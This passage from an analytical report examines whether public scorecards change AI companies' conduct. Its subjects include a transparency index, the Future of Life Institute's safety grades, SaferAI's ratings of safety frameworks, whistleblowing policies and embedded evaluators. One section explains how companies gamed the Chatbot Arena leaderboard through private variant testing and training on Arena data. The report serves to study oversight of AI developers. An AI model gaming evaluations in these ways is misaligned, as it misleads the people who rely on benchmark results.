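The index seems to matter most to companies whose customers can use the information. In 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safety tests. IBM advertises its models on these grounds. However, Amazon sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, and with so few companies the pattern could have other causes.

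Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, the reputation route would be weak, because the pressure would stop once a company ranked safely in the middle.

Companies are also more willing to publish results that help them sell. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk tests when they released them. Good capability scores attract customers, while evidence that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it.

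An index can also affect companies by influencing legislation. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition influenced the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. That law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject on which companies have consistently disclosed least. But Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. Smaller open-source developers had published theirs, so it was feasible. The requirement took effect in August 2025, but penalties didn't start until August 2026.

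None of this shows how the same companies would have behaved without the index. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that companies rarely explain why they change. They pointed to Kogen's research on an older index that ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. After studying the index's internal documents and interviewing people from 11 companies and 14 campaigning groups, Kogen concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. A similar study of AI companies could show whether low scores reach the managers who decide what to disclose.

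### Gaming a ranking of AI models

AI companies have put far more effort into rankings of how good their models are. Chatbot Arena, an influential ranking, lets anyone type a question and vote on answers from two unnamed models. Each model's score depends on its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a famous company, but companies can still choose which models to enter.

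*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million Chatbot Arena contests, involving 243 models. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

Testing many versions can raise a company's score even if none of them is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions all deserve 1,300 points, but luck in the voting typically moves each measured score by about 10 points either way. The best of the 27 will then score about 1,320 on average, while a company that enters one version can expect 1,300. Further votes would gradually remove this advantage, but the company may have announced its ranking by then.

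Private testing lets developers learn what people think of an unfinished model, and users benefit if developers release the version that users prefer. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing, but they object that companies could hide the scores they didn't like, and that nobody guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Companies can also train their models on the questions that Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

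That result resembles the first-year gains at Florida's failing schools, which were larger on the official test than on the test that didn't count. Practising on real users' questions may well make a model more helpful to those users, but ArenaHard is too similar to the Arena to show whether the model has improved at anything else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about models that adapted to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

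Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed its model to users too rarely. The paper recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently, limit the number of private versions per company and show models to users more evenly. These changes would help smaller competitors, but would also make the scores more reliable for everyone.

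The transparency index is easier to check, because it publishes each company's answers along with the scores, so readers can judge whether an answer deserved its point. Almost all of IBM's answers in 2025 followed the format of the examples the researchers had sent. This may have helped IBM reach 95 points, but its answers also contained facts that most competitors withheld, such as the $10 million cost of building its model. Readers can't check most companies' own test results in the same way, because only AI21 Labs and IBM released what outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

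## AI safety scorecards: their record and what the other evidence implies for them

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety four times since December 2024, so we can ask whether the companies changed between grades. According to the two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the index is meant to create reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profit before safety.

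For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's policy for testing and controlling its most dangerous models. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

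Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence from public documents and sent every company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A counts as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
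|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
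| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has led every edition, but no company has ever scored above a C+. In July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score improved, but its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth because xAI and Z.ai had dropped.

The reviewers' most serious finding of 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause if a model came too close to a stated danger level. In some cases, the companies did this by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

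### Why a grade can change when conduct doesn't

The six-company average rose most between the first two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, when the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed some of the reviewers. The first edition, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), is therefore a poor baseline for measuring progress.

Moving an indicator from one category to another can also affect grades. Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- in July 2025 to B in July 2026, even though the company had published a whistleblowing policy in between. Over the same period, the institute had moved companies' lobbying, on which Anthropic does relatively well, from governance to information sharing.

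Only four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had served on every panel, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. If four reviewers grade a domain and one gives a company a C where a predecessor gave it a B, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. A smaller drop, of 0.03, took OpenAI from a C+ to a C between the last two editions.

Companies also get credit for answering the survey. Taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers supply evidence for other indicators, on which a company that doesn't answer may score zero. In 2026 Google scored 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, which it had only described in the survey, while OpenAI, which had published its policy, scored 5.4. xAI had answered the earlier surveys but not that year's, which may explain some of its fall.

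New indicators can lower a company's grade even if its behaviour hasn't changed. The 2026 edition added serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain, and Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D-. xAI's grade in that domain couldn't fall because it was already an F.

A company can also get worse without losing marks. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, even though a reviewer in the same edition said the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The grade rose because the framework had become more detailed, which counted for more than the one promise the company had broken.

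In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants of whether AI helps people create biological dangers. A year later, no company had run such trials on the flagship models under review, but Anthropic's risk assessment grade was still C+.

### Scoring the promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's method to 12 companies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

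A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This can help a manager persuade colleagues that a better policy is feasible, since a competitor has already adopted each part of it.

The ratings measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more or less than that. Most frameworks also leave companies discretion over major decisions like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider", so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word.

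California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, allows fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own safety frameworks. The threat of a fine could encourage companies to keep their promises or to make vaguer ones. SaferAI's ratings discourage vagueness, but a company's lawyers may worry more about the fine than about a low rating.

Other groups check whether companies keep their promises. In February 2026 one such group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that those commitments were by then legally binding under SB 53. The allegation is not proof by itself, but it shows how a tracker could work through the oversight route, by giving a regulator a specific alleged breach to investigate.

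### What companies did after being graded

Answering the survey is the clearest response to the Index, because no law required it. Three of seven companies answered in summer 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025). Five of eight answered that winter, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the respondents. Five of nine answered in 2026, when Meta joined them and xAI dropped out.

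The institute's press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the five responses a win for transparency. They did produce new information. In 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time, but disclosing this doesn't make outside testing happen any earlier.

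The publication of **whistleblowing policies** looks like a stronger success for the Index until we compare the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–July 2024 | OpenAI faces a scandal over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing policy |
| December 2024 | First AI Safety Index |
| July 2025 | Second Index advises Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their policies; a separate campaign begins |
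| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Third Index; Anthropic publishes a partial policy |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; OpenAI publishes a longer policy |
| July 2026 | Fourth Index finds no full public policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI |

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy before the Index existed, so the Index can't have caused that. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) advised the other four American companies to do the same, and only one did. Anthropic told the institute that autumn that it expected to share more soon (Future of Life Institute, *Whistleblowing policies*, 2025), and in December it published rules for reporting breaches of its safety framework.

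By then Anthropic was also facing the campaign by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, and a new law, SB 53. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. However, SB 53 was about to require large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers. According to the Index's summary of those provisions, they don't require the company to publish its policy, so the law alone doesn't explain Anthropic's decision.

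OpenAI's revised policy grew from three pages to 13. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that it at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had sent privately. But OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, and SB 53 evidently influenced the new version, which refers to the law and links to the state attorney general's page for whistleblowers. Even so, the policy didn't commit OpenAI to the monthly updates to whistleblowers that the law requires.

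Meta's survey answer also points to the law. The company said, in almost exactly the wording of SB 53, that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk.

Competition may also have contributed. The Information presented OpenAI's revision as outdoing Anthropic and suggested that it could put pressure on other companies. But AIWI's founder told Transformer, in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

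**Safety frameworks** have even more possible causes besides the scorecards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many AI companies promised to publish one. SB 53 now requires large developers to do so, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give a framework to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty in January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article from The Paypers. More than half of the frameworks counted by the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) were announced in 2025, as these rules were taking shape, and the Index's own 2026 report links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines.

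Companies outside the Index provide a rough check on its effect. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft have never been graded, yet all three published frameworks. Z.ai promised one in Seoul but still hasn't published it, despite appearing in all four editions of the Index and receiving repeated recommendations to publish. Being graded was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for publishing one. Z.ai may differ from the others because it works under Chinese rules, and American state laws probably matter less to it.

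Companies haven't always made their safety frameworks stricter when revising them. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), though some experts welcomed other parts of that revision. OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks rose from D- to C in the next Index.

Companies may also respond by changing their political positions. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. The following July, reviewers still criticised OpenAI's shifting stance. In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted compulsory national safety rules and would support state laws until Congress acted. This matches the Index's advice, but a company facing different state laws may prefer a single national one regardless of the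 Index.

Mistral, which came last, rejected the method instead. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Index penalises companies that let anyone download their models and add their own safety controls. The objection is reasonable for some measures, such as whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

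### Who could act on a grade

The previous evidence suggests that a score works best when somebody the provider cares about sees it. For AI companies, several groups could matter.

| Audience | What it could do | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Switch to another chatbot | No evidence that the grades made them switch |
| Business buyers | Demand better safeguards or change supplier | Trade press reported the grades, but there is no evidence that buyers acted on them |
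| Staff | Press managers or leave | AIWI urged staff to ask for published policies; no evidence that grades affected recruitment |
| Investors | Avoid low-scoring companies | SpaceX valued xAI at about $250 billion two months after its D |
| Legislators | Make good practice compulsory | California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws, but nothing shows that the Index caused them |

The xAI example is weak evidence about investors, because Elon Musk controlled both companies and they exchanged shares, not cash. But it shows that a bad grade doesn't always prevent a large deal.

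eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the grades in front of business readers, with a warning that they don't certify how safely a particular model performs. A bank choosing a model for customer service may care more about wrong answers and leaked data than about plans for superintelligence. The overall grade mixes all of these.

Some buyers want fewer restrictions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The company had a financial reason to weaken its limits, and a better safety grade would hardly have made up for losing the contract.

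### How well scorecards meet the other conditions

The grades seem to reach people inside companies, since somebody has to approve what goes into the survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was already affecting internal discussions. Tegmark has an interest in believing this, and interviews with managers would be better evidence.

Letter grades are easy to read but also easy to overinterpret, as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C shows. Even the institute's 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Publishing the reviewers' individual grades anonymously, or at least their spread, would show readers which differences are meaningful.

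The scorecard's evidence is more recent than the evidence in most hospital reports. The institute stopped collecting it for the July 2026 edition on June 3. But AI changes faster than hospital care, and the winter 2025 edition missed models that four companies released in the few weeks before publication.

Whether companies believe the grades is harder to judge. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and Axios notes that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and the institute had recruited signatories for that statement. A company could fairly object to losing credit for disagreeing with its grader's campaign. The Wisconsin hospitals acted on a report whose data they distrusted, but that report came from employers who paid them.

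Some of the advice is specific, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but nobody yet knows how to follow other parts of it, such as proving that a company can control superintelligence. Anthropic's grade for existential safety was D+ in both 2024 and 2026, and no company has ever received a higher grade in that domain.

Executives at AI companies have the authority and money to make most changes, but if they slow down to make a system safer, they have to worry that a rival will take over the whole field in the meantime. A hospital that delays an operation for safety doesn't usually have that worry. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if other leading developers did the same.

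Finally, companies can expect another grade within about six months. This should help maintain the pressure on them, although it doesn't guarantee cooperation, as xAI's withdrawal from the survey shows.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have also begun letting some independent evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

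These arrangements have some of the strengths of private reports to hospitals. An evaluator inside the company can discuss details with the engineers responsible and observe things that a public scorecard cannot cover, such as how staff use a model before release. The institute, by contrast, has to assume that companies' official statements are true.

The hospital studies in Quebec and Wisconsin are a reason for caution about private feedback. Embedded evaluators may do better than the private reports in those studies because they stay in contact with staff, and because managers have a reason to listen when findings may be published. Managers have less reason to listen if redactions or delays hide the worst findings.

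Evaluators' reports also don't necessarily compare companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle apply the same measures to each, but the two companies have agreed to different terms. Participation is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can stay out, as some American stroke hospitals could.

### The case for and against expecting change

Supporters of scorecards can point out that companies have often met the Index's requests when doing so was easy. Google and Meta described whistleblowing policies that they hadn't published, and in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark cited Google's disclosures as an improvement. The few leading companies watch each other closely, so one company's better policy could spread to others, as pollution cuts spread among rated firms and their rivals.

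Small disclosures could also have larger effects later. A scorecard might prompt a company to replace a vague promise with a measurable one. If a group tracking such promises then finds a breach, California can seek a fine. The threat of that fine might lead the company to keep its promise, even if a breach wouldn't drive customers away.

The case against the Index is that, while it was being published, companies weakened the commitments that would cost them most. All four companies that weakened their pause pledges had already received several public grades. The Index didn't stop them, though they might have retreated further without it. Poorly rated polluters likewise improved most where improving was cheap.

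Scorecards seem likely to get companies to disclose more and write better policies. They are much less likely to make a company delay a profitable model while its competitors carry on, unless a regulator or a major customer also insists. The evidence so far can't settle this, because laws, campaigns and scandals arrived at the same time as the grades.

### A feasible test

There are too few leading AI companies to divide into three groups, as researchers did with clinics and hospitals, but researchers could randomise recommendations instead. If a scorecard made ten specific recommendations to each of 12 companies, a lottery could assign 40 of the 120 to immediate publication, 40 to a private letter that the institute promises never to publish, and 40 to publication after six months.

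Before the lottery, the researchers would write down what counts as carrying out each recommendation. After six months, assessors who don't know which group a recommendation was in would check whether the company had carried it out. Comparing the three groups would separate the effect of publicity from that of private feedback.

With 40 recommendations in each group, the test could reliably detect only a large effect. If companies would have carried out 10% of the recommendations anyway, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. Repeating it in a second edition would give the same chance of detecting a rise to about 27%. These figures assume that companies decide on each recommendation separately, so the true power would be lower if one decision settled several.

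The design would need some safeguards:

- The recommendations should leave out anything that SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code already requires, so that legal deadlines affect the result less.
- All companies that receive the same recommendation should get it in the same way, because a public recommendation to one could influence its rivals. This would reduce the number of independent comparisons.
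- The institute shouldn't delay or hide a warning about an urgent danger for the sake of the experiment.

Companies might also move staff from the unpublished recommendations to the published ones, which would make publicity look more effective than it is. To check for this, researchers could compare each company's total number of improvements with its total for the previous six months.

At least half of the recommendations should concern conduct, such as finishing outside tests before staff widely use a new model. Embedded evaluators with access to internal records could check whether companies followed them. If publicity affected compliance only with the recommendations about documents, the scorecard would be changing what companies publish but not how they handle their models.
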